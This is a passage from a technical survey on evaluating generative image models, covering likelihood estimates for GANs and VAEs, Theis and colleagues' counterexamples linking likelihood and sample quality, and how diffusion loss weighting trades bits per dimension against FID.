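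To find out how much too low the estimates were, they also ran the procedure in reverse. The reverse run starts from a list that the model could really have used to produce $x$ and gives an estimate that tends to be too high, so the true value lies between the two. Such a list is known for images the model itself generated, but not for real photographs. On 1,000 generated images per model, the gap between the two estimates was under 2 nats for five of their six networks and about 10 nats for the sixth, the larger GAN.

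The six networks were a small and a large version of each kind of model, with 10 and 50 numbers in $z$. The table shows the average log-likelihood, in nats, of 1,000 digits. The Parzen estimates used a million samples, which took about as long to compute.

| Model | Test digits | Training digits | Parzen estimate, test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, large | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN, large | 627 | 648 | 300 |
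| GMMN, large | 593 | 607 | 277 |
| VAE, small | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN, small | 329 | 347 | 260 |
| GMMN, small | 347 | 359 | 263 |

The large VAE's log-likelihood is 364 nats higher than the large GAN's, but the Parzen estimate puts the gap at 51. The small VAE also gets a higher Parzen estimate than the large one, although the large one is better by 286 nats. Looking at samples is no more reliable, since Wu and colleagues couldn't see a difference in quality between samples from the small and large GANs, whose log-likelihoods differ by almost 300 nats.

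Comparing the training and test columns can show whether a model overfits, which nearest-neighbour figures cannot settle. The large VAE scores 307 nats higher on its training digits than on test digits, which is substantial overfitting. For the large GAN the difference is only 21 nats, no more than the uncertainty in its training score, so this GAN did not simply memorize its training data, despite the suspicion that GANs do. Grover and colleagues likewise found that their invertible GANs had almost identical exact likelihoods on training and held-out images.

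The GAN's actual weakness was that it left out part of the data. Among 100 of its samples were 37 ones and a single two. But getting the proportions of digits wrong by a factor of ten can lower the log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats, so the wrong proportions explain almost none of the 364 nats. Wu and colleagues then used the algorithm to find the lists that came closest to reproducing particular real digits. For some digits, including some from the training set, the GANs and GMMNs had no list that came close.

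The same comparison shows how misleading lower bounds can be. A tighter relative of the ELBO, which averages over many guesses from the encoder, put the large VAE at 826 nats, while the annealed estimate was 991. During training this bound began to fall after 200 passes through the data, as if the model were starting to overfit. The annealed estimate held steady, so the overfitting was mostly in the encoder, and the images the model could produce fit the data as well as before.

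Annealed estimates of log-likelihood tend to be too low for a VAE or a GAN, because the algorithm estimates the probability itself and usually underestimates it. For an energy-based model, it instead estimates the total that turns raw scores into probabilities, and underestimating that total makes every probability too high. This is why Bengio, Yao and Cho (2013), who had energy-based models in mind, warned in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* that annealed estimates are usually too optimistic.

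The check with generated images doesn't guarantee that the method is as accurate on real ones, which may be harder for the model to reproduce. Wu and colleagues tested only small networks on handwritten digits, with settings that require about 1.6 million passes through the decoder for each test image.

The added noise is a bigger reservation, because the score is for the GAN plus noise, not the GAN alone. Choosing the best noise width raised the large GAN's score by about 79 nats on held-out digits, far too little to close the gap to the VAE. But the noise has a large effect on the scores themselves. The large VAE's 991 nats amount to about 6.2 bits per pixel, not much better than a uniform guess. A VAE that could adjust the noise for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, or about 4.0 bits. One of Grover and colleagues' invertible networks, which needs no added noise, reached 3,335 nats,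 or about 1.9 bits.

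## Why a good likelihood allows bad samples and a bad one allows good samples

A model's log-likelihood, even when computed exactly, and the visual quality of its samples are poor guides to each other. Theis and colleagues argued this using models they constructed on paper instead of training. One makes perfect-looking images but has a very poor held-out likelihood, while another has an excellent likelihood but outputs static 99% of the time.

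### A lookup table with invisible noise

The first model stores $N$ training images, $x_1,\dots,x_N$. To draw a sample, it picks one of them at random and adds Gaussian noise too weak for anyone to see. Its density is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The samples look like real photographs because, apart from the noise, they are real photographs.

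The table gives a new photograph almost no probability. Suppose it holds the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255, and a held-out photograph differs from its nearest stored image by 30 levels (root mean square). The squared distance contributes $30^2/2=450$ nats per colour value, or about 650 bits per dimension, where a uniform distribution scores 8. The same model scores about 1.4 bits on its training images, so comparing the two likelihoods shows the overfitting.

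In this example, stronger noise improves the held-out score until the standard deviation reaches 30 levels, which gives about 7 bits per dimension. But noise that strong is plainly visible, and the score is still far worse than the 4.70 of a single multivariate Gaussian.

Theis and colleagues also let the table store altered versions of the photographs, such as shifted copies. The held-out likelihood would then reveal the problem, but a nearest-neighbour check would not.

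### A good model hidden in static

The second construction comes from van den Oord and Dambre (2015), who wanted to explain why their own image models had good likelihoods and unrealistic samples. Let $g$ be the density of a model with an excellent likelihood, and let $w$ be the density of white noise, which looks like television static. The new model draws from $g$ with a probability of 1% and from $w$ otherwise:

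$$m(x)=0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,w(x).$$

Ninety-nine samples in a hundred are static. The density $w(x)$ is never negative, so dropping the second term can only make the sum smaller. For every image $x$, therefore,

$$\log m(x)\;\ge\;\log\big(0.01\,g(x)\big)\;=\;\log g(x)-\log 100.$$

The static lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log 100$, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the score worsens by at most about 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to change the second decimal place in most tables. Theis and colleagues note that different models' log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

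Compression gives an intuitive reason why the log-likelihood drops so little. A program that stores images using $m$ can begin each file with a 6.64-bit code meaning "this image came from the good model", then store the image exactly as it would using $g$ alone. This adds less than a byte to the file, however large the image is, so the increase per pixel shrinks as images get larger.

Nothing is special about 99%. If a share $\delta$ of the samples are images that the good model would never produce, the cost is $-\log(1-\delta)$:

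| Share of samples that are static | Cost per image (nats) | Cost on CIFAR-10 (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0003 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.002 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.006 |

A model that makes only one good image in 1.7 billion can score within 0.01 bits per dimension of a good model, and researchers do use differences that small to rank models. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) uses the white-noise example as a reason not to rely on likelihood, because the score does not help diagnose how a model fails.

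### Realistic samples at the same price

Theis and colleagues then replaced the white noise with the lookup table. The new model draws from the good model 1% of the time and outputs a stored training image, with invisible noise added, the other 99%. The inequality holds for any second component, so the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. The same change would therefore give any model with a good likelihood and ugly samples realistic samples and a nearly identical likelihood.

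A paper might report attractive samples and an excellent held-out likelihood for the same model, but the two results could come from different parts of it. If the table stores shifted copies of training images, a pixel lookup finds no match. Comparing the likelihood on training and held-out images doesn't reveal the copying either, because a shifted copy with such weak noise gives practically no probability to the original photograph. Arora and Zhang's birthday test or a lookup with copy-detection features would probably catch this model.

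### Why the static does little harm in other tasks

One might conclude that likelihood is a useless measure, since it barely registers 99% static. Theis and colleagues reply that the mixture with static would still work well for many purposes. Suppose the task is to predict something, $y$, from an image $x$. In classification $y$ is a label, and in inpainting $x$ is the visible part of a picture and $y$ the missing part. Each component now needs its own predictions, so the joint model is

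$$m(x,y)=0.01\,g(x)\,g(y\mid x)+0.99\,w(x)\,w(y\mid x).$$

Dividing by $m(x)$ gives the prediction for a particular image,

$$m(y\mid x)=\alpha\,g(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,w(y\mid x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{0.01\,g(x)}{0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,w(x)}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the probability, given the image, that it came from the good model. Dividing top and bottom by $0.01\,g(x)$ turns it into

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+99\,w(x)/g(x)}=\sigma\big(\ln g(x)-\ln w(x)-\ln 99\big),$$

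where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Static comes 99 times as often as good samples, which subtracts only 4.6 from the bracket. The other two terms are far larger. If the good model needs 3 bits per value for a real photograph and white noise needs 8, the difference over 3,072 values is 15,360 bits, or about 10,600 nats. The weight left for the noise component is then around $10^{-4600}$, so the mixture classifies photographs exactly as well as the good model does.

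Far weaker evidence would be enough, since the weight on the good model reaches 99% once its advantage on an image is 9.2 nats, or 0.004 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Sampling from scratch is the only case with no image to supply that evidence, so the weight stays at 1%. The same model can therefore be excellent at filling in half a photograph but very bad at generating a whole one.

### How close to the optimum a model has to be

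A model with the best possible likelihood has zero divergence from the data, and Theis (2024) points out in *What makes an image realistic?* that its samples are then indistinguishable from real data. A small enough divergence also rules out mostly bad samples, but it has to be very small.

A convenient measure here is the total variation distance between the data distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$,

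$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_A\,|p(A)-q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx,$$

where $A$ can be any set of images. It is the largest disagreement between the two about how probable anything is. Real photographs are practically never static, so if the total variation is 0.1, at most about 10% of the model's samples can be static. For the mixture with 99% static it is at least 0.99.

Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the KL divergence in nats:

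$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that a small divergence keeps every probability computed from one distribution close to the same probability under the other. For the inequality to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1, the divergence must be at most $2\times0.1^2=0.02$ nats. That is 0.029 bits per image, or about 0.00001 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

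The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of a sharper bound, which helps most when one of the probabilities is small. Here the sharper bound follows from sorting all images into two groups, those that could be real and those that could not. Real data always fall in the first group, and the model's samples do so with probability $1-\delta$. Merging images into groups cannot increase a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least $-\log(1-\delta)$, the value in the table above. A divergence below 0.105 nats therefore keeps impossible images under 10% of the samples. This threshold is about five times the one from Pinsker's inequality, but it is still only 0.00005 bits per dimension.

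Published models differ by far more than the 0.00001 bits per dimension that Pinsker's inequality requires. On CIFAR-10, van den Oord's best network of 2016 beat the runner-up by 0.07, about 7,000 times as much. That network scored 3.00. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50, and nobody knows how far that is from the optimum. The 2016 network was therefore at least half a bit per dimension from the optimum, or more than 1,000 nats per image, even though its score was the best at the time.

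Even if we knew the entropy of natural images, likelihood measurements would be too coarse to confirm that a model had come close enough to it. *StAD* (2026) describes a faster way to compute a diffusion model's likelihood and compares it with the standard estimator on the same trained models. The two average scores differed by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and about 0.07 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10 that is 43 nats per image, about 2,000 times the 0.02 nats that the guarantee allows. The difference is even harder to measure on larger images. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, where Shen and colleagues report 2.59 bits per dimension, a model could produce static for 99% of its samples and add only 0.00014 to its score.

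A model with a large divergence, say 1,000 nats from the optimum, may still produce beautiful images, either because it copies training images or because its errors are in details nobody notices, such as the exact distribution of sensor noise. Shen and colleagues describe likelihood as sensitive to fine detail and to the exact values of individual pixels, and small errors in thousands of pixel values add up to far more than 4.61 nats.

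### The objection that nobody trains such mixtures

These models are deliberately unrealistic, but one counterexample is enough to refute the inference from a good likelihood to good samples, or the reverse. No researcher would mix an image generator with static, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly that mixture. Only measurements on trained models can show what training usually produces.

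Theis and colleagues cite a result that seems to contradict their argument. Gerhard and colleagues (2013) found that models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that people more often mistook for real. But the study used small image patches, and every model in it was trained to minimise the same KL divergence. Theis and colleagues expected that the correlation might vanish with different models or a different training objective.

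There is also a less artificial way to arrive at the same numbers. Suppose that at every step an autoregressive model of CIFAR-10 images gives 0.15% of its probability to values that never occur in that position in real images and that send the rest of the picture off course. The chance of avoiding all of them is $(1-0.0015)^{3072}$, or about 1%. On real images the cost is $-3072\log(1-0.0015)$, which is 4.61 nats. So a tiny error repeated at every step has the same effect as the mixture, with 99% bad samples and almost no loss in likelihood. (A single wrong pixel would rarely ruin an image, so real models should do better than this.)

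Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model only slightly for removing bad samples. If 99% of a model's samples were static, eliminating them would improve the training score by at most 4.61 nats, whereas predicting every pixel better by 0.01 bits per dimension would improve it by 21 nats.

### Fitting one Gaussian to several clusters

The mixtures show that a model can have a good likelihood and still produce implausible samples. A toy experiment in the same 2015 note shows why likelihood training can cause such samples. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, which formed separate clusters. One round Gaussian cannot match several clusters, and the best compromise depends on how one measures the distance between the two distributions. They tried three measures.

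The first was the KL divergence, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The second was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares both distributions with their average $r=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r).$$

The training objective of GANs is related to it, although in practice what a GAN optimises can be very different. The third was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

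$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')-2k(x,y)+k(y,y')\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

in which $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the data, $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the model, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby points. It is zero when points from the two distributions are as similar to each other as points within each distribution are.

Minimising JSD or MMD gave a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data. Minimising the KL divergence gave a broad Gaussian that covered all the data but also a lot of empty space. Each result was the same whether Theis and colleagues started the search from the maximum-likelihood fit or from random positions.

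A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Half of the data lie around −5 and half around +5, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 5.1. About 44% of its samples fall between −3 and +3, where only 2% of the data are. A Gaussian centred on the right-hand cluster with a standard deviation of 1 produces only plausible samples but misses half of the data. The table gives the distances in nats; lower is better.

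| Single Gaussian | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, centred on the gap | 0.94 | 3.71 | 0.26 |
| Narrow, on one cluster | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The first column corresponds to likelihood, and the narrow model scores very badly on it because it gives almost no probability to half of the data. The narrow model scores slightly better than the other on JSD, though. The average $r$ is always at least half of $p$, so $p$ is never more than twice $r$, and JSD can't exceed 0.69 nats however much of the data a model misses.

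The same effect appears outside toy problems. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) trained a neural network by maximum likelihood on simulations of a phase transition in nuclear physics. The network learned both separate peaks in the data but wrongly placed probability in the region between them.

### Which way round to measure the divergence

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, built a general argument on this asymmetry. He assumed that people judge a sample by how surprising it is given what they know about real images, and that this knowledge is accurate. The average surprise is then $-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]$, the usual cross-entropy with the two distributions swapped. A model could minimise it by producing the single most probable image every time, so Huszár subtracted the entropy of $q$ to reward variety. This gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$,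 the second column of the table.

This reversed divergence heavily penalises a model for producing anything the data would not contain, but penalises it little for missing parts of the data. Huszár concluded that anyone who only wants realistic samples should not train by maximum likelihood. He acknowledged that the reversed divergence is impractical to minimise, since that requires the density of the real data and people have only examples. He recommended adversarial training instead, because JSD behaves like something between the two directions, and changing the proportions of real and generated images that the second network is trained on moves the objective towards either one. His first assumption, that unsurprising images look realistic, also has problems.

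When a model is too simple for its data, maximum likelihood tends to give a broader fit than the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) or reversed KL. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) extended adversarial training to a large family of divergences, including both directions of KL. They fitted one Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture under several of these. The best standard deviation was 1.83 under the usual KL divergence, 1.75 under JSD and 1.63 under reversed KL. Maximum likelihood minimises the usual KL divergence, so it corresponds to the broadest of these fits.

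The choice of divergence is a weaker explanation of why GANs made sharper pictures than likelihood-trained models. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same image generator on 168,103 photographs of classrooms with three different divergences, one of them the KL divergence that corresponds to maximum likelihood, and judged the three sets of samples equally realistic. Goodfellow had previously believed the explanation, but his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives this as a reason to abandon it, since GANs trained for maximum likelihood still make sharp samples and still leave out much of the data. The tutorial adds that the reversed divergence favours covering as many clusters as the model can represent, whereas GANs often cover fewer, and therefore attributes the omissions to the training procedure.

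Later GANs support that diagnosis. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) compares models on a set of images of 1,000 distinct kinds. An early GAN called DCGAN produced 99 of them, and the paper's own GAN produced all 1,000.

Diffusion models have made Huszár's practical advice outdated. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes them as combining likelihood-based training with remarkable sample quality, which his argument gave little reason to expect. His argument assumes that the model is too simple for its data, but a flexible enough model can cover separate clusters without filling the space between them. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) tests a relative of diffusion models on data with two clusters. With only four generation steps, the model covers both clusters and puts 0.41% of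 its samples where there are no data. By the formula for the mixtures, these stray samples lower the log-likelihood by only about 0.004 nats, so a held-out likelihood would be a very poor way to detect them.

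## Likelihood and sample quality in trained image models

Measuring how far likelihood and sample quality diverge in trained models requires a sample quality score to compare with bits per dimension. Most papers use FID.

### What FID rewards

To compute FID, a researcher runs a set of real images and a set of generated images through the Inception classifier and keeps 2,048 feature values for each image. The researcher then works out the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, and treats each set as a multivariate Gaussian with that mean and covariance. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

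$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. With only one feature the formula would reduce to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Distorted images usually raise the score by shifting the features, and missing kinds of image raise it by making the features vary too little. The formula doesn't account for novelty. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored random sets of real ImageNet training photographs against the whole training set. A set of 10,000 photographs scored 4.13, 30,000 scored 1.37 and 50,000 scored 0.85. DiT-XL/2, a well-known diffusion model, scores 1.92, so a program that output 30,000 stored photographs would beat it. A program that held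 only 10,000 photographs and output each one five times would score 3.47.

The scores of the real photographs also show that FID falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images, even when image quality stays the same. Two FIDs are comparable only if they come from image sets of the same size.

### One network trained in two ways

The cleanest way to compare likelihood training with other training is to keep the network the same. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) does this with Real NVP, an invertible generator with an exact density, like those of Grover and colleagues. It trains the model on 32 by 32 pixel photographs of celebrities, once by maximum likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN. In the GAN, a second network called the critic learns to give high values to real images and low values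 to generated ones. The gap between the critic's average values for the two sets approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The network trained by maximum likelihood scored 4.27 bits per dimension on held-out faces. The adversarially trained network scored more than 8 bits, worse than a uniform guess, yet its faces looked more coherent. The difference was clearest with a shallow version of the network, which learned only locally coherent patches when trained by maximum likelihood.

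A single image with a density of zero would make the average infinite, so Danihelka and colleagues checked all 19,867 held-out faces and found that every one had a poor density. The network's own samples scored −1.12 bits per dimension, which is 9.12 bits better than a uniform guess, or a density about 560 times higher for each colour value. The network had concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume, and the real faces lay outside it. Danihelka and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues' method of estimating GAN likelihoods could not have found this, because it adds noise of a fixed width to the generator's output.

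They also trained a separate critic, not used in training the generators, to measure the distance to held-out faces. Among the networks trained by maximum likelihood, the deepest was closest to the data according to the critic and the shallowest had the worst likelihood, so the two scores were consistent. Likelihood and sample quality diverged only when the training objective changed.

The critic was also better than likelihood at detecting overfitting in the adversarially trained networks. It placed their samples closer to the training faces than to test faces. The networks' likelihoods were about the same on training and held-out faces, which would normally suggest no overfitting.

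### Where a diffusion model's bits go

Three years later, diffusion models showed the same split between likelihood and sample quality without any adversarial training. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with two losses: the standard lower bound on the log-likelihood, and a simplified version that gave less weight to removing faint noise. Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive model from van den Oord's group, is a useful comparison.

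| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Diffusion, likelihood bound | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Diffusion, simplified loss | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

The simplified loss cost 0.05 bits per dimension, about 106 nats per image, and cut FID to less than a quarter. The Inception score, an older measure that rewards varied images that the classifier can label confidently, agreed: it rose from 7.67 to 9.46. The autoregressive model had much the best likelihood of the three and much the worst samples. (The diffusion scores are bounds, so the true likelihoods may be somewhat better.)

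"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (Ho et al., 2020) reports an FID of 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. This gap is weak evidence of copying because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, and a smaller reference set raises FID even for a perfect model. The likelihood is better evidence here. It was only 0.03 bits per dimension better on the training images than on the test images, which suggests little overfitting.

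They then broke down the 3.75 bits by treating the model as a compression program that sends an image in stages, from coarse to fine. After the first 0.12 bits per value, the receiver can reconstruct the image with a typical error of 12 brightness levels out of 255. By 1.78 bits, the error has fallen to 0.95 of a level, which is too small to see. The other 1.97 bits, more than half of the total, are used only to make every value exact.

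The bits that encode imperceptible detail count as much as any others in a log-likelihood. A model that coded this detail 10% more efficiently would improve its score by about 0.2 bits per dimension without making its images look better.

### How the loss weighting moves the two scores

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. The training program takes an image $x$, mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z=\alpha x+\sigma\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the noise. It does this at many noise levels, which one can describe by $\lambda=\log(\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. High $\lambda$ means faint noise. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the commonly used training losses have the form

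$$\mathcal{L}_w(x)=\frac12\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\|\hat\epsilon(z;\lambda)-\epsilon\|^2\,d\lambda,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction. The losses differ only in the weight $w(\lambda)$ that they give to each noise level. If the weight is 1 everywhere, the loss is the negative ELBO plus a constant, so minimising it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

The other popular losses give much less weight to faint noise. The table applies Kingma and Gao's formulas to pixel values between −1 and 1, the usual scale. It compares the weight on noise of one brightness level with that on noise of about 128 levels, which hides nearly everything in an image except the rough layout.

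| Training loss | Weight on faint noise, relative to heavy noise |
|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 1 |
| Noise prediction with the cosine schedule | 1/64 |
| Flow matching | 1/128 |
| EDM | 1/308 |

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion, and EDM is a 2022 diffusion model that its designers tuned for sample quality.

A perfect network would minimise all of these losses at once, because the best prediction at one noise level does not depend on the weight given to another. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so the weighting determines where they make their errors. The likelihood bound gives a lot of weight to faint noise, which obscures only pixel detail, so a network trained on it uses much of its capacity and training on that detail. The other losses favour accuracy on shapes and layout, which the network has to predict while the noise is still heavy.

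It would be wrong to conclude that good samples require abandoning likelihood. Kingma and Gao proved that when $w$ never falls as the noise gets heavier, as with flow matching, the weighted loss is itself a likelihood bound, but for noisy images. Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be the KL divergence between the true noising process and the model's version of it, counting only the part of the process from time $t$ onwards. The clean image is at $t=0$, and $\mathcal{L}(0)$ is the usual bound, up to a constant. The prediction error at one noise level gives the rate at which $\mathcal{L}(t)$ changes there. Integration by parts turns the weighted sum of these rates into

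$$\mathcal{L}_w(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{dw}{dt}\,\mathcal{L}(t)\,dt+w(\lambda_{\max})\,\mathcal{L}(0)+\text{constant},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the faintest noise. Once $w$ is scaled to reach 1 at the heaviest noise, the weights in this formula are positive and add up to 1. The loss is therefore an average of likelihood bounds over images with random amounts of added noise, and clean images typically have a very small share in it. Added noise wipes out fine detail, so the model gets almost no credit for predicting that detail. Kingma and Gao trained ImageNet models with several weightings of this kind and got FIDs that matched the best published results of the time.

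### Published scores side by side

Researchers who want the best likelihood and researchers who want the best images now choose different weightings, and their results have drifted apart. In October 2025, Shen and colleagues compared their likelihood-focused diffusion model with earlier ones. These are the CIFAR-10 rows that have both scores, in order of likelihood:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
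|---|---|---|
| W-PCDM, likelihood weighting | 2.35 | 6.23 |
| Shen and colleagues' model | 2.50 | 10.18 |
| MuLAN | 2.55 | 17.62 |
| i-DODE | 2.56 | 11.20 |
| DiffEnc | 2.62 | 11.20 |
| VDM | 2.65 | 7.60 |
| ScoreFlow | 2.80 | 5.34 |
| Flow matching | 2.99 | 6.35 |
| Stochastic interpolants | 2.99 | 10.27 |
| ScoreODE, third order | 3.38 | 2.95 |
| ScoreODE, second order | 3.44 | 2.37 |
| W-PCDM, EDM weighting | 10.31 | 2.42 |

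The three best FIDs belong to the three models with the worst likelihoods. Across all twelve rows, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.65, so a model with a better likelihood tends to have a worse FID. Researchers calculated the likelihoods in several ways, some only as bounds, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Shen and colleagues trained for far fewer steps than most of the others and did not try to optimise their samples.

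The table lists W-PCDM, a model that builds images in several stages, with two weightings. With EDM's weighting, it has one of the best FIDs but a likelihood worse than a uniform guess, much like the adversarially trained Real NVP. Switching to the likelihood weighting gives it the best likelihood in the table but more than doubles its FID.

Yet the likelihood-weighted W-PCDM beats seven of the other eleven rows on both scores, including VDM, the 2021 model whose weighting it borrowed. Data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images, can also help both scores. In another comparison, augmentation improved i-DODE from 2.57 to 2.42 bits per dimension and its FID from 10.74 to 3.76. A better architecture or more varied training data can reduce errors at every noise level, whereas reweighting the loss mostly moves errors from one level to another.

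On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, Shen and colleagues' model had a better likelihood than flow matching (3.01 against 3.53 bits per dimension) but a worse FID (14.76 against 5.02). Increasing the small amount of noise that their method adds to images at the start improved the likelihood and made FID slightly worse.

### Changing models partway through

If faint noise determines the likelihood and heavier noise determines how images look, a combination of two models should be able to keep the strengths of both. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tried this with EDM and VDM in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. EDM did the early, noisiest steps of generation, and VDM took over once the noise had fallen to a chosen level. Neither model needed further training.

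In the CIFAR-10 results below, the noise levels are the switching points converted to brightness levels out of 255, again for pixel values between −1 and 1.

| Noise level at which VDM takes over | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never (EDM only) | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 1.5 | 2.69 | 2.03 |
| 4.5 | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 14 | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| 41 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| From the start (VDM only) | 2.64 | 9.37 |

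Replacing EDM with VDM only where the noise is weaker than half a brightness level closes two thirds of the likelihood gap between the two models and leaves FID almost unchanged. Some of this likelihood gain may come from VDM having been trained on fainter noise than EDM. With the switch at 4.5 brightness levels, the combined model matches or slightly beats VDM on likelihood and EDM on FID. Switching at much higher noise levels doesn't improve likelihood further and makes the images worse.

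On the small ImageNet photographs, the best combination matched VDM's likelihood of 3.72 bits per dimension and had an FID of 6.58, better than both EDM (7.38) and VDM (9.85). Esfandiari and colleagues don't claim the best results on either score. Their wider comparison includes CTM, a 2023 model trained partly with a GAN loss and with data augmentation, which reached 2.43 bits per dimension and an FID of 1.87 on CIFAR-10. So the trade-off between likelihood and sample quality isn't inevitable.

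Improving the training loss may not improve the samples. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points, and averaged the models' predictions at every step of generation. By Jensen's inequality, the squared error of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the individual models' average squared error. The loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280 and the likelihood improved. FID worsened from 4.79 for the single models to 4.98 for the average, and KID, a related score that drops the assumption of Gaussian features, hardly changed.

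On larger photographs of faces, averaging four models improved FID slightly, from 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single model scored 21.7. Averaging helped FID when the members were weak, but the benefit shrank as they trained for longer. Eventually averaging made FID worse, although the training loss kept improving. Razafindralambo and colleagues also followed a single model through training and found that its loss on held-out images dropped early and then levelled off, while its FID kept improving.

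### Whether FID is to blame

All of this could reflect a defect in FID. If FID ranks image quality wrongly, a model with a better likelihood and a worse FID might produce better images.

FID can be zero for two different distributions. Vashist and colleagues give the example of a standard bell curve and a uniform distribution between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is zero, although only the bell curve produces values beyond ±1.73. FID also relies on the Inception network, and Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) note in *RA-ClipScore* that this network ignores features unrelated to ImageNet. They add that a single number can't reveal an implausible combination such as a baby with a beard.

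Vashist and colleagues also tested precision and recall, which are meant to separate realism from variety. For precision, the auditor draws a ball around the features of each real image that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball, and recall is the same calculation with the two sets exchanged. In many dimensions these balls are huge. When Vashist and colleagues progressively damaged 5,000 photographs until the damage was plain to see, precision and recall both stayed at 1.00.

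They propose the Chamfer distance instead. With $f$ for the feature network, the fidelity half is

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\|f(y_j)-f(x_i)\|,$$

the average distance from each generated image $y_j$ to its nearest real image $x_i$. The coverage half measures the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. On the damaged photographs, the fidelity distance rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0.

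They then scored recent ImageNet generators with features from DINOv2, a newer self-supervised network. (Both distances are multiplied by 100.)

| Model | FID | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 76.17 | 62.56 |

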